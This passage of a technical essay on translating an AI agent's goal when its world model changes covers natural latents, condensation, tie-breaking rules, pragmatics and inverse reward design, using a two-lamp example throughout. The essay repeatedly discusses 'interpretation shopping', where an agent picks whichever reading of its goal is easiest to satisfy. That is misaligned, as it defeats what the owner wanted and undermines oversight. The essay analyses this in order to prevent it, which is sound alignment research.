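They want to interpret an evaluator's feedback rather than translate an agent's goal, so their model of the evaluator's beliefs has to be good enough for that purpose but not exactly right. They therefore also require Ψ to convert the features the evaluator would believe are present, according to the new description, into the features the evaluator actually believes are present. They prove that if such a matrix exists, the new description can express every goal and pattern of feedback that the old one could.

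Their theory fits the two lamps closely. Let a and b be 1 or 0 according to whether lamps A and B are lit. In every recorded state a = b, so the old feature "on" equals wa + (1 − w)b for any weight w. Setting w = 1 gives "A lit", w = 0 gives "B lit" and w = ½ gives half credit. The other two readings, "both lit" (ab) and "at least one lit" (a + b − ab), are not linear in a and b. Linearity excludes "at least one lit", which symmetry could not, and symmetry excludes every weight except ½, so only half credit meets both conditions.

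The result depends on the list of features. If the list also includes "both lamps are lit", then "both lit" and "at least one lit" become linear too, and all three symmetric readings are possible again. An agent that can choose how to describe its new model could therefore choose features that give the reading it prefers, even if the rule it then applies is value-blind.

Lang and Forré characterise exactly which goals feedback cannot distinguish. Two goals are indistinguishable if their difference is zero in everything the evaluator has judged, and the ambiguity matters if that difference is not zero in something that could happen. For the lamps, a − b is such a difference. In one of their examples, an evaluator rates four blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. A goal that rewards security flaws then fits the ratings as well as the true goal does. If the learner knows what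 the evaluator believed about each block, adding one block in which the evaluator notices a flaw removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misjudges the first flawed block. Similarly, if features a and b are fixed and the translation must be linear, one judgement about a room where only lamp A is lit would determine w.

Whether the concepts in real systems relate linearly is an empirical question. Lang and Forré's own results are theoretical, but they point to sparse autoencoders, which linearly map a language model's internal activity to features people can interpret, and they propose building models of evaluators' beliefs out of large pretrained models.

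### One program for every model

Arbital describes a way to avoid using maps between models. The designers write one program that finds the valued object in any model the agent might adopt, and the agent reruns it whenever its representation changes. The designers don't need to know in advance how a model will represent carbon. The program could search for things made of six smaller things of one kind, six of another and six of a third, and that share parts with four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. Repeated translation can lose a little information at each step, as the corridor map did in the middle of the corridor, but the program starts from the original description every time.

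The program can only search models it can read. If the agent considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis, a successful one might work by simulating a large universe in which a civilisation evolves and learns to predict what the agent's camera will show. No general rule could find diamonds in such a program. Arbital therefore suggests limiting the agent to hypotheses in a more transparent language, such as networks of causes and effects, in which "the cause of a picture of a diamond" at least has a meaning. The hope is that the best hypothesis in a rich enough language would already have a category for diamond. However, a causal network could still simulate an unreadable program.

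The rule is value-blind as long as the program takes only the model as input, and not the agent's plans. It can't be goal-blind, because the description of the goal is part of the program. The wording of that description also determines the result in cases its author may not have considered. Read strictly, the tetrahedral pattern above requires six neutrons and so excludes carbon-14. A looser pattern that requires only things bound to four similar things would include silicon, whose atoms form the same kind of crystal. Neither result involves shopping, but both follow from the wording rather than from any thought about what the designers wanted.

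Looking for causes also has a weakness, which Arbital calls Christiano's hack. An agent that can reason about distant superintelligences may conclude that one of them is feeding images to many simulated copies of the agent. If the agent can't tell itself apart from those copies, the most probable cause of its diamond pictures is whatever the superintelligence wants it to be. When a search returns several candidates, Arbital recommends asking the programmers rather than having the agent pursue a mixture of them.

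An agent could also shop for interpretations if it is allowed to choose between models that predict equally well. The program may give different results when it searches each of them, so the agent could pick the one in which the program finds a goal that is easy to satisfy. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the choice of model as value-blind as the program.

### Natural latents

Arbital offered only the hope that a good model would contain a category for the valued object. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that under certain conditions one model's concept must be recoverable from another model.

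They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values, but they may explain the values with different latent variables, which are hidden quantities that a model introduces to account for what it observes. Two properties of a latent matter:

- Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known. If X₁ and X₂ are two batches of rolls of the same loaded die, the die's bias mediates between them, since the batches have nothing else in common.
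- Redundancy means that X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone. Five hundred rolls give a good estimate of the bias, and either batch will do.

A latent with both properties is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is another approximate example. Any reasonably large portion of the gas reveals it, and two portions that are not too close together share little information apart from it.

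The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate. If Alice's is also redundant, and therefore natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he has. The proof in the exact case starts from redundancy, which means that Alice's latent equals both some function f₁(X₁) and some function f₂(X₂). Because Bob's latent mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of it, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But these two are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines a single value of Alice's.

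Conversely, no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. For the same reason, he could use X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

The results also hold approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of a thousand. The median of each batch records whether heads or tails came up more often. Seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the median of the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

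Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to help their concepts survive into later theories. They do not discuss utility functions, but their result is simple to extend to them. Let Alice be the agent's old model and Bob its new one. If the goal refers to a natural latent of the old model, the theorem gives a function g from the new latents to the old one, and U∘g is the translated goal. This rule is goal-blind because g depends only on the probabilities. It would also give a shopper no choice of translation, at least for situations to which the models assign some probability.

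### When the lamps stop moving together

That last qualification determines what the theorem implies for the lamps. Let X₁ be the state of lamp A and X₂ the state of lamp B. As long as the lamps always switch together, their shared on/off state is a natural latent. It can be determined from either lamp, and once it is known, the state of one lamp gives no further information about the other. The theorem correctly makes "neither lit" correspond to "off" and "both lit" to "on". It implies nothing about the mixed states, where only one lamp is lit, because they have probability zero.

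When the agent starts to switch the lamps separately, the mixed states become possible and the natural latent disappears, because a function of A's state and a function of B's state can agree in all four combinations only if both are constant. If the lamps vary independently, a constant qualifies as a natural latent, but it carries no information, so a goal that refers to it is empty. If they are still partly correlated, no exact natural latent exists.

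Suppose each lamp is lit half the time. The table compares two candidate latents, the state of lamp A (standing in for the old shared state) and a constant. The error of lamp A's state is the uncertainty about it that remains after seeing lamp B, and the error of the constant is the information the lamps still share.

| How often the lamps differ | Error of the shared state (bits) | Error of a constant (bits) |
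|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 |
| 1% of the time | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 11% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% of the time | 1 | 0 |

The old concept is better than the constant up to about 11 per cent, and worse beyond that. The agent's own behaviour determines where it falls in the table, so it can end the guarantee by breaking the old regularity. It also has a motive to do so, because separating the lamps makes the easy plans possible.

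The choice of observables matters just as much. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the left and right halves of lamp A's bulb. The halves always light together, so "A lit" is a natural latent over them, however the two lamps behave. Dividing lamp B's bulb the same way makes "B lit" a natural latent over its halves. Both match the old "lamp on" throughout the agent's past. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on some way to divide what they observe into parts. A goal translator would have to fix that division in advance, or the agent could choose the parts that give the translation it prefers.

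They also assume that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. A discovery that changes the agent's predictions breaks this assumption, though the agent can restrict X₁ and X₂ to matters on which the old and new models still agree. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that near agreement is not enough. In its counterexample, X₁ and X₂ are the input and output of a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so fifty bits of evidence are enough to turn one model into the other, which is very few compared with the million bits in the channel. Yet the first agent has an approximate natural latent that contains the whole message, while the second has an empty one.

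A partial repair constructs each agent's latent by resampling, replacing each observable with a fresh draw from its distribution given the others. The agents still disagree about how likely each value of the latent is, but in this example they agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value implies about the message. A general bound also exists, but it weakens as the number of observables grows. One commenter on the post questioned whether anyone should want a repair, since a short report of one good experiment can rightly lead researchers to redescribe an entire system. This is a concern for goal translation, because a small amount of evidence may remove the concept that a goal depends on.

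Another approach is to look from the start for a latent that is natural in both models. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024), a latent that is robustly natural over a mixture of several distributions is natural over each of them. A designer could therefore search a mixture of the old and new models for a robustly natural latent. If the search succeeds, the goal can be expressed using a concept that holds in both models. This cannot help with the lamps once they vary independently, because the only natural latent in the new model is then the constant.

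### Condensation

A single natural latent can only crudely describe a world with many overlapping concepts. Condensation, a theory by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, extends the idea to many latents at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk, where clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, the clerk fetches every notebook that has any of those tags. The aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched. With a single notebook, the clerk would have to fetch everything to answer a simple question, while a separate notebook for each question would repeat whatever the answers have in common. The best arrangement puts shared material in shared notebooks, which then look like concepts. In a later post, *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski calls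 the resulting property local relevance, meaning that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question.

In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables and the notebooks are latents. A condensation is perfect if answering any set of questions requires fetching no more information than the answers contain. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates this with 36 points drawn from four clusters that form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones uses no excess information to describe the whole sequence, but it does badly on most smaller sets of points. A model with separate latents for the groups, the clusters and their common shape does much better on those sets.

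Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must share their concepts, meaning that each concept in one is a function of the matching concept in the other. A concept here is a latent together with all the more widely shared latents above it. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result, where one latent contributes to every variable and everything else belongs to individual variables.

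Condensation gives a more useful answer than natural latents when the lamps stop switching together. While they switch together, one notebook with both tags holds their shared state. Once they vary independently, the best arrangement has one notebook for A and another for B, whereas natural latents offered only a constant. Any agent that condensed the same variables well would arrive at the same two concepts. But the theorem compares two descriptions of one set of probabilities, and here the probabilities have changed. Condensation identifies the parts from which a new goal could be built, but it does not determine whether "lamp on" should become A, B or some combination.

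The exact theorem is also too strict for most real data. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a looser condition called almost perfect condensation. If the latents contribute to sufficiently different sets of variables, two such condensations should still match one to one. Without that separation, a small set of latents in one condensation determines each latent in the other. Eisenstat's example is a random walk that two models summarise at different intermediate points. The summaries don't match individually, but a few from one model allow a confident guess at any one from the other. That would be enough to translate a goal, since U∘g needs only a function from the new latents to the old one.

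Eisenstat is looking for more natural examples, but the condition doesn't fit some everyday objects well. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's position and general shape and another the details of a branch. The condition works well if the tree is much larger than the branch, because an observer can then infer the tree without looking at the branch. When the sizes are closer, information about one gets mixed with information about the other. People's goals often concern objects that overlap in this way. The theory is still developing. Eisenstat's talk *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (2026) presented an approximate uniqueness theorem for latents of this kind, and *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) attempts to connect the looser condition with the original measure of information fetched.

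Demski notes that the theory ignores the cost of computation, that even approximately perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, and that the rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial. Demski also suggests thinking of the starting variables as questions of interest to us. A translation based on condensation is then goal-blind only if the designers choose the questions without reference to the goal, and they may have good reason to take the goal into account. Adding the question "is there enough light to read by?" would make the theory track a distinction that the lamps' owner probably cares about. The rule would still be value-blind as long as nobody chose the question for the plans it makes easy.

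## Breaking ties between readings that fit equally well

A value-blind criterion can rank several readings equally highly. If the agent may choose freely among them, it can still pick the one that is easiest to satisfy. A translation rule therefore needs a way to break ties, and the tie-breaker must also be value-blind.

### Where ties come from

Symmetry causes some ties. Suppose σ relabels the new model's states without changing its dynamics or sensor predictions. If φ is a translation, then φ∘σ, which relabels each state before translating it, gets the same structural score, because that score doesn't depend on labels. For example, swapping the two lamps turns "A lit" into "B lit", so no purely structural criterion can separate these readings. A deterministic rule that ignores labels can't return only "A lit", because it would have to return "B lit" once the lamps' names were swapped,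 even though the structure hadn't changed. It must return either both readings or a reading that the swap leaves unchanged. The symmetry prior returns an unchanged reading, but there is more than one.

Respecting a symmetry can also be a mistake. The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes robotic surgery that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. The dog's organs all work, but it starves because its molecules now have the opposite handedness to those in any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. The geometric change is the same in both cases, but it matters for the dog because people want the dog to go on living, which depends on the handedness of its molecules.

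Other ties arise because the old model had one term where the new one has several. Pärnpuu treats changes in the level of detail as a broad class of ontology identification problems. Some are simple reductions. Others involve multiple realisability, where one old kind can consist of several different new ones, or incommensurability, where the old and new terms do not correspond. In *Putnam's Paradox*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) mentions Hartry Field's example of the word "mass" in Newton's physics. Relativity has two candidates for it, rest mass and a relativistic mass that grows with speed. They are almost equal at everyday speeds, so Newton's usage fits both, and Lewis concludes that such a term refers equally to each. If an agent's goal is to increase an object's mass, accelerating the object would work only if "mass" means relativistic mass.

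Some ties are questions of value. Arbital compares the status of carbon-14 to that of chimpanzees. People who are used to valuing whole human minds learn that minds have parts, and that a chimpanzee has some of these but not others. It can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language, which nests phrases inside phrases. A scientist could know all of this exactly and still not know how much a chimpanzee's interests should count. Anyone who translates "person" into brain regions and abilities answers that question, intentionally or not.

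### Examples that contain no values

*Implications of automated ontology identification* develops this concern into an argument against translating concepts automatically. It considers an AI system called a predictor, which forecasts what sensors will show, and a simple function called a reporter, which answers a yes-or-no question by reading the predictor's internal computations. In the main example, the question is whether a diamond is still in its vault after some plan. The reporter learns from people's answers in an "easy set" of cases that they can judge reliably, such as plans that use only one of the vault's mechanisms.

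The post sets two requirements. The reporter must be conservative, meaning that it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may err in the other direction. It must also be helpful, meaning that it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. If some method always finds such reporters, the argument runs as follows:

1. Train a reporter on the easy set. Because it is conservative, every new "yes" is correct.
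2. Add the new cases to the easy set, and train another predictor and reporter on the larger set.
3. Repeat. If a suitable predictor always exists, the process has no natural stopping point until it covers every case.

This is hard to believe, because in some of the remaining cases people would revise their concepts in ways that depended on their goals. The post gives the example of a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot then arrived from another country without the required licence. The organisers had several reasonable ways to classify this pilot, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A reporter that handled every case would have to anticipate such choices, but its training data contained only answers to factual questions, so the post asks where it could have got the information about values. The post argues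 that limiting the reporter to familiar cases doesn't avoid this question, because knowing when people would want to revise a concept also requires knowledge of their values.

The post describes this as a step towards an impossibility result, not a proof. The post is about reporters, but the concern also applies to goals. The agent's past corresponds to the easy set, and a translation extends the old goal beyond it. If the right extension depends on what people want, and nothing in the record reveals that, the translation rule has to choose an extension on some other basis.

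Several commenters thought the puzzle asked for too much. One argued that a concept need not have a correct answer in every case. The reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a planner could look for plans that lead to a clear "yes". The agent with two lamps can do this by lighting both, since its record already classes that state as "on". But if lamp B is broken, the agent can only choose between darkness and a mixed state, so it must decide what the mixed state is worth.

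Another commenter objected that the post starts with questions that have objective answers and later includes cases where those questions no longer have a clear meaning. The assumption that a suitable predictor always exists becomes stronger as the set of cases grows. An implausible conclusion is then a reason to doubt that assumption, but not necessarily to doubt that conservative reporters exist.

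A shorter argument doesn't need the repetition. If two situations have the same easy set and the same labels but different correct answers in some further case, no method can be right in both, so a safe one must decline to say "yes". For example, an owner who needs lamp A and an owner who needs lamp B could have given the same instructions and left the same record. One response in the discussion was that this argument would also rule out learning to tell cats from dogs from labelled pictures, since the labels always fit some other distinction too. People and machines do learn such things, but only because they begin with assumptions about which distinctions are likely.

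The record may also contain some information about values. If every pilot in the examples was either both licensed and experienced or neither, a system could notice that the two features always went together and refuse to judge a pilot who had only one of them. It would still need an assumption about which features matter, because the examples might also fit a rule about pilots' first names. The mirror-image dog shows how hard it is to decide which features matter. Every new case differs from the old ones in some way, so the system must refuse only when the difference is one that people care about, or it would never extend a concept to new cases.

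Errors can also accumulate when an agent changes its model repeatedly. One commenter considered a reporter that makes one error in 1,024 decisions and extends its own training set about half a million times. The chance that it never makes a mistake is about 1 in 10²²³. Another commenter suggested that confidence should fall as a system moves away from its original examples, and attributed the paradox to trusting guesses as much as those examples. A goal translator should likewise keep the original record separate from readings it later chose to break ties.

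### How little structure determines

If the record does not settle a tie, the criterion's own assumptions have to. Nelson Goodman showed how much these can depend on vocabulary. Let t be some future date. Something is "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words support conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after t. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green" and "blue". The two languages are symmetrical, so no test of syntax or semantics can show which words are suitable for prediction.

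Simplicity criteria have the same weakness. Suppose the agent describes the lamps by two facts, whether A is lit and whether the lamps match. These determine the state as fully as "A lit" and "B lit" do. "A lit" is still a single fact, but "B lit" becomes "A is lit and the lamps match, or A is unlit and they don't". A rule that chooses the shortest description now selects "A lit", although the two readings tied before. If the agent instead describes the lamps by whether B is lit and whether they match, the same rule selects "B lit". Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, but even a small difference is enough to break a tie.

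Goodman's solution was entrenchment. "Green" is a better word for prediction than "grue" because people have used it, or other words for the same things, in many more predictions. A designer could use entrenchment as a value-blind criterion, since a word's history doesn't depend on what an agent can achieve. But it favours established concepts, and translation is hardest when the concepts are new. For example, nobody distinguished lamp B from lamp A before the agent discovered them. Goodman's theory also supports neither of two conflicting hypotheses if their terms are equally entrenched.

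The mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised a more general problem in 1928, when he objected to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the world. In logic, a relation is a set of ordered pairs. If the old model arranges three states in order, then any three things x, y and z have the same structure under the relation consisting of the pairs (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z). The claim that some relation has this structure therefore means only that enough things exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman's conclusion that, on a view like Russell's, only questions of cardinality (how many things there are) remain open to discovery.

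De Blanc's method avoids the worst of Newman's problem because it compares specific relations, the transition and sensor matrices, and because actions and sensor symbols mean the same thing in both models. The problem returns if the agent can choose which relations in its new model correspond to the old ones, because with enough freedom it could find a copy of the old corridor in almost any large set of states.

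Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, described a similar problem for beliefs and desires. Suppose we interpret a person by giving every possible world a probability and a desirability, and require only that the person's behaviour make sense given these numbers. Call two worlds equivalent if the person has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Swapping the numbers of two equivalent worlds never affects how well the interpretation fits. After enough swaps, we can reach an interpretation that fits the person's behaviour equally well but on which the person wants everything out of sight to be horrible.

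Lewis's remedy was to add natural properties, which reflect real similarities between things. Without some way of ranking properties, every possible grouping of things counts as one, and Lewis remarked that "too much structure is no better than none" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if the properties it uses are more natural, and the best interpretation balances naturalness against fit. Green is more natural than grue, and a desire for long life is more natural than a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis suggests that the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that others become less natural as the chain of definitions linking them to physics gets longer.

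For a goal translator, naturalness would exclude many odd readings that fit the record, such as "A lit until Tuesday and B lit after that". It helps less with the ties above. "A lit" and "B lit" are equally natural. "Six protons" has a shorter definition than "six protons and six neutrons", so naturalness probably favours it, but that doesn't show that the person who asked for diamonds would want carbon-14. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, all perfectly natural properties are equally natural, so ties occur even at the top of the scale. Lewis expected some indeterminacy to remain.

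Philosophers also disagree about how much naturalness achieves in its original setting. *Structural Representation Again* (2013) concludes that considering only natural relations avoids Newman's objection, at least at first sight. The Ramsey sentence of a theory replaces its theoretical terms with the claim that some suitable properties and relations exist. Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, argues that restricting these to natural ones would still not make the sentence a plausible account of the theory's structure. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, argues that the theory of meaning in *Putnam's Paradox* is unattractive and was never Lewis's considered view. A designer also needs a measure of naturalness that an agent can compute. Natural latents might provide one, but they too leave the mixed lamp states open.

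Hilary Putnam argued that any constraint on interpretation is just more theory, because the words that state it are themselves open to interpretation. Lewis replied that an interpretation must conform to the constraint itself, not just make a statement of it true. Similarly, if designers write "prefer natural properties" into an agent's goal, the agent must translate "natural" as well, and may find an easy reading of it. Designers can avoid this by building the preference into the procedure that selects readings.

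### Orders, lotteries and averages

When the criteria leave several readings tied, the designers need a procedure that can choose one without further reasons. One option is a fixed order, such as alphabetical order. If "A lit" comes first, the agent lights lamp A regardless of what the lamps cost. This procedure is value-blind only if the names are assigned without regard to cost, since an agent that learns the costs before naming the lamps can call the cheaper one A.

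A lottery avoids this problem as long as the agent can't influence the draw. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Peter Stone argues in *The Luck of the Draw* that lotteries are useful because they keep bad reasons out of a decision. They also keep out good reasons, so they are appropriate only when the bad reasons they exclude outweigh the good ones. A lottery suits a tie between readings because the criterion has already taken account of fit, so the draw loses little by ignoring it, and the main reason left to exclude is ease. A lottery over all the candidates, including those that fit badly, would lose much more.

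The odds in a draw between readings need not be equal. The review notes, citing Matt Cavanagh, that preventing partiality and giving everyone the same chance are separate requirements. Blindness requires only that the odds don't depend on how easy each reading is to achieve. For example, a draw that gives "A lit" a 70 per cent chance is blind if nobody chose that figure because "A lit" is easier to achieve.

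Someone also has to decide which result of the draw stands for which reading. Jon Elster points out in a lecture published online by the Tanner Lectures (2024) that another lottery cannot always settle this, so at some stage a person must simply pick. With a fair coin, the pick makes no difference if made before the toss, but determines the result if made afterwards. The list of entries also matters, because if a shopper enters three slightly different versions of "A lit" against one of "B lit", "A lit" wins three times in four.

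Even a fair lottery commits the agent to a reading that may be wrong. Suppose the owner is equally likely to have meant either lamp, and satisfying the owner is worth 10. An agent that lights one lamp at random has an even chance of being right, for an expected benefit of 5. Lighting that lamp subtracts 2 on average, leaving a net value of 3. Lighting both lamps is certain to satisfy the owner and subtracts 4, leaving a net value of 6.

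An agent can gain this advantage by averaging the tied readings. With equal weight on "A lit" and "B lit", each lamp is worth 5, as in the half-credit reading, and the agent lights both lamps at the original costs of 1 and 3. If lamp B's cost rises to 6, the agent lights only A, which yields 5 − 1 = 4, because lighting both yields 10 − 7 = 3 and lighting only B yields 5 − 6 = −1.

The weights are value-blind and the translated utility function has not changed, but the agent's behaviour now depends on which lamp is easier to light. If a reading that calls for one lamp has weight w, the agent lights that lamp only when it costs less than 10w. For lamp B, the limit is 10 under "B lit" alone and 5 under the average. The limit falls further as more readings tie. With five tied lamps it would be 2, and the agent would leave B unlit even at its original cost of 3.

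This isn't interpretation shopping, since the agent doesn't choose the weights based on the score they allow, and any planner weighs benefits against drawbacks. But an owner who needed lamp B would be just as badly off as under interpretation shopping. To tell the two apart, a tester has to examine the translated utility function as well as the agent's behaviour.

Averaging also requires a common scale, because a reading with larger numbers would otherwise have more influence. One solution is to divide each reading by its range, meaning the difference between the highest and lowest utility it gives to any state, before costs. This keeps the rule blind, and both lamp readings have a range of 10. If the range were instead the difference between what the agent could attain and what it would get by doing nothing, the rule would again depend on how easy each reading is to satisfy.

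At the original costs, the attainable ranges are 9 for "A lit" and 7 for "B lit". Dividing each reading by its range and scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives "A lit" a weight of 0.44 and "B lit" a weight of 0.56. When B's cost rises to 6, its attainable range falls to 4 and its weight rises to 0.69. Lamp B is now worth 6.9, more than its cost, so the agent lights both lamps. The rule gives more weight to the harder reading, which is the opposite of what a shopper does, but it still fails the test for blindness. An agent could also shift the weights by making a lamp harder to light.

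Rescaling can even stop the agent from acting. If B costs 9.5, the attainable range of "B lit" is only 0.5, and its weight is 0.947. Lamp B is then worth 9.47 and lamp A is worth 0.53, which are less than their costs of 9.5 and 1. The agent therefore lights neither, although lighting A alone would be worthwhile under equal weights.

| Way of breaking the tie | Does B's cost affect the translated goal? | Lamps lit if B costs 3 | If B costs 6 | If B costs 9.5 |
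|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, "A lit" first | No | A | A | A |
| Lottery | No | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| Average with equal weights | No | both | A | A |
| Average rescaled by attainable range | Yes | both | both | neither |

The agent could instead ask its designers which reading they meant. Or it could choose the plan with the best worst-case result across the tied readings, which here means lighting both lamps whenever their combined cost is below 10.

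## When ease is evidence of what was meant

Lotteries and averages are for ties that the evidence cannot break. But an agent that ignores ease may see a tie where an ordinary listener would not. Suppose someone in a room with one lit lamp and one dark lamp asks for the lamp to be on. Most listeners would light the dark one, because there would be no point in asking for a lamp that is already on. They infer what the speaker meant from how easy each reading is to satisfy. An agent strictly forbidden to consider ease would have to ignore this evidence, which is the most serious objection to value-blind translation.

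### Requests that have a point

The inference relies on an assumption about how people make requests. In *Linguistic Acts*, Alston (1964) listed four conditions that go with asking someone to open a door. The context picks out a particular door, it is not already open, the hearer can open it, and the speaker has an interest in getting it open. If the door is already open, the hearer can do nothing to comply, and if the hearer cannot open it, the request is pointless. An interpretation of a request can therefore be unlikely because it would be too easy or too hard to satisfy.

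Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, treated this as one case of a general condition that a speech act must have a point. He added that listeners assume speakers meet this condition. For example, if a lecturer tells Smith to pay attention, the audience assumes that Smith was not obviously paying attention already.

People still make pointless requests. In Alston's examples, one speaker asks for a door to be opened without having looked at it, and another knows it is open but wants the hearer out of the kitchen. Both have made the request, so making it doesn't depend on the door being closed. Alston concluded that the speaker takes responsibility for conditions like this one, and so must accept "the door is already open" as a relevant complaint. An agent could test what its owner meant by replying that lamp A is already lit. An owner who meant A will see a flaw in the request, while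 an owner who meant B will think the reply is irrelevant.

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) explains such inferences by assuming that speakers cooperate. Cooperative speakers give as much information as their purpose requires and avoid ambiguity. An owner who sees that only one of two lamps is dark can say "the lamp", since only one needs lighting. If both were dark and the owner wanted a particular one lit, a cooperative owner would say which. Grice stated these maxims for exchanges of information and noted that the scheme needs widening to cover directing other people's actions. Speakers can cancel an implication by adding that they do not intend it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paul Grice*). If the owner adds "I know A is lit, and I want it to stay lit", the inference that the owner meant B fails.

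### A posterior for the two lamps

Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence should count. Change the lamp example so that the owner always knew about both lamps, and only the agent's old model ran them together. A photograph shows the agent that when the owner set the goal "lamp on", lamp A was lit and lamp B was dark, both in plain view. Consider only the readings "A lit" and "B lit", and give each a starting probability of one half. Suppose an owner who meant A would have set this goal with probability 0.1, and an owner who meant B with probability 0.6. Then

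P(B | goal) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86.

The 0.1 is above zero because people make mistakes and have ulterior motives. Only the ratio of 6 to 1 affects the answer. If the agent weights the two readings by the posterior, lamp B is worth about 8.6, compared with 5 under equal weights. If lighting B carries a penalty of 6, this agent lights it, while an agent with equal weights does not.

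The same calculation gives different answers when the owner saw something else. The probabilities are again invented.

| What the owner saw | Probability of the goal if the owner meant A | Probability of the goal if the owner meant B | Posterior for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lamps dark | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| A lit, B dark | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| A dark, B lit | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| A lit, B dark and without a bulb | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

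In the second row, the evidence counts against the easier reading, which required no work. In the last row, it counts against the harder reading, assuming people ask for the impossible even less often than they ask for what they already have.

The 0.1 also depends on the assumption that the owner was asking for a change. Many goals are standing instructions to preserve something, and people reasonably give those while the thing is in good order. If an owner who cared about A would have set the goal to keep the lamp lit with probability 0.9, the posterior for B falls to 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4, and the evidence now favours A. The agent has to know which kind of instruction it received before it can infer anything from the lit lamp.

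### What the owner believed

It also has to know what the owner believed. Donald Davidson studied an extreme version of this problem, in which an interpreter starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language. Which sentences the speaker holds true depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes, so the interpreter has two unknowns. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, she settles one by assuming that the speaker believes what she would believe in the same position. This assumption is part of the principle of charity, and it lets her attribute false beliefs when the speaker's history makes them more reasonable than true ones.

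A request has the same two unknowns. If the owner set the goal from another room and could see neither lamp, the fact that A is lit is no evidence, and the posterior stays at one half. If the agent thinks it equally likely that the owner could or couldn't see the lamps, the probability of the goal given A is the average of 0.1 and 0.6, which is 0.35. The posterior for B is then 0.6 / 0.95, or 0.63.

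Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, extended charity from beliefs to desires. He asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes, wants and means. A crude principle of charity would make Karl agree with us wherever possible. The version Lewis preferred allows for errors we would have made with Karl's evidence and training. A further principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Setting a goal is an action, so a reading of the goal should make setting it sensible, given what the owner knew. This justifies using ease as the owner saw it, even if the owner was wrong.

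Charity about desires is harder for an agent to apply. Lewis's interpreter assumes that Karl shares her basic values, apart from the effects of his training. Lewis answered the complaint that these values are only her opinion by asking whether she should use an opinion she doesn't hold. But an agent in an ontological crisis has no settled values in its new model. If it used the reading it already favoured, charity would only confirm that reading. Its designers therefore have to supply the assumptions about what people tend to want. Charity will also fail to decide between some interpretations, since, as Davidson accepted, incompatible ones can fit a speaker equally well.

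### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built a working method on a similar idea. They treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in the setting the designer had in mind. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target and expects it to meet only grass and dirt, but it meets lava. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in the lava-free setting Alice imagined, so the robot should consider that reward as likely to be what she wants as the one she wrote.

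The method needs a model of how designers choose. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that a designer who wants w will state the reward s is

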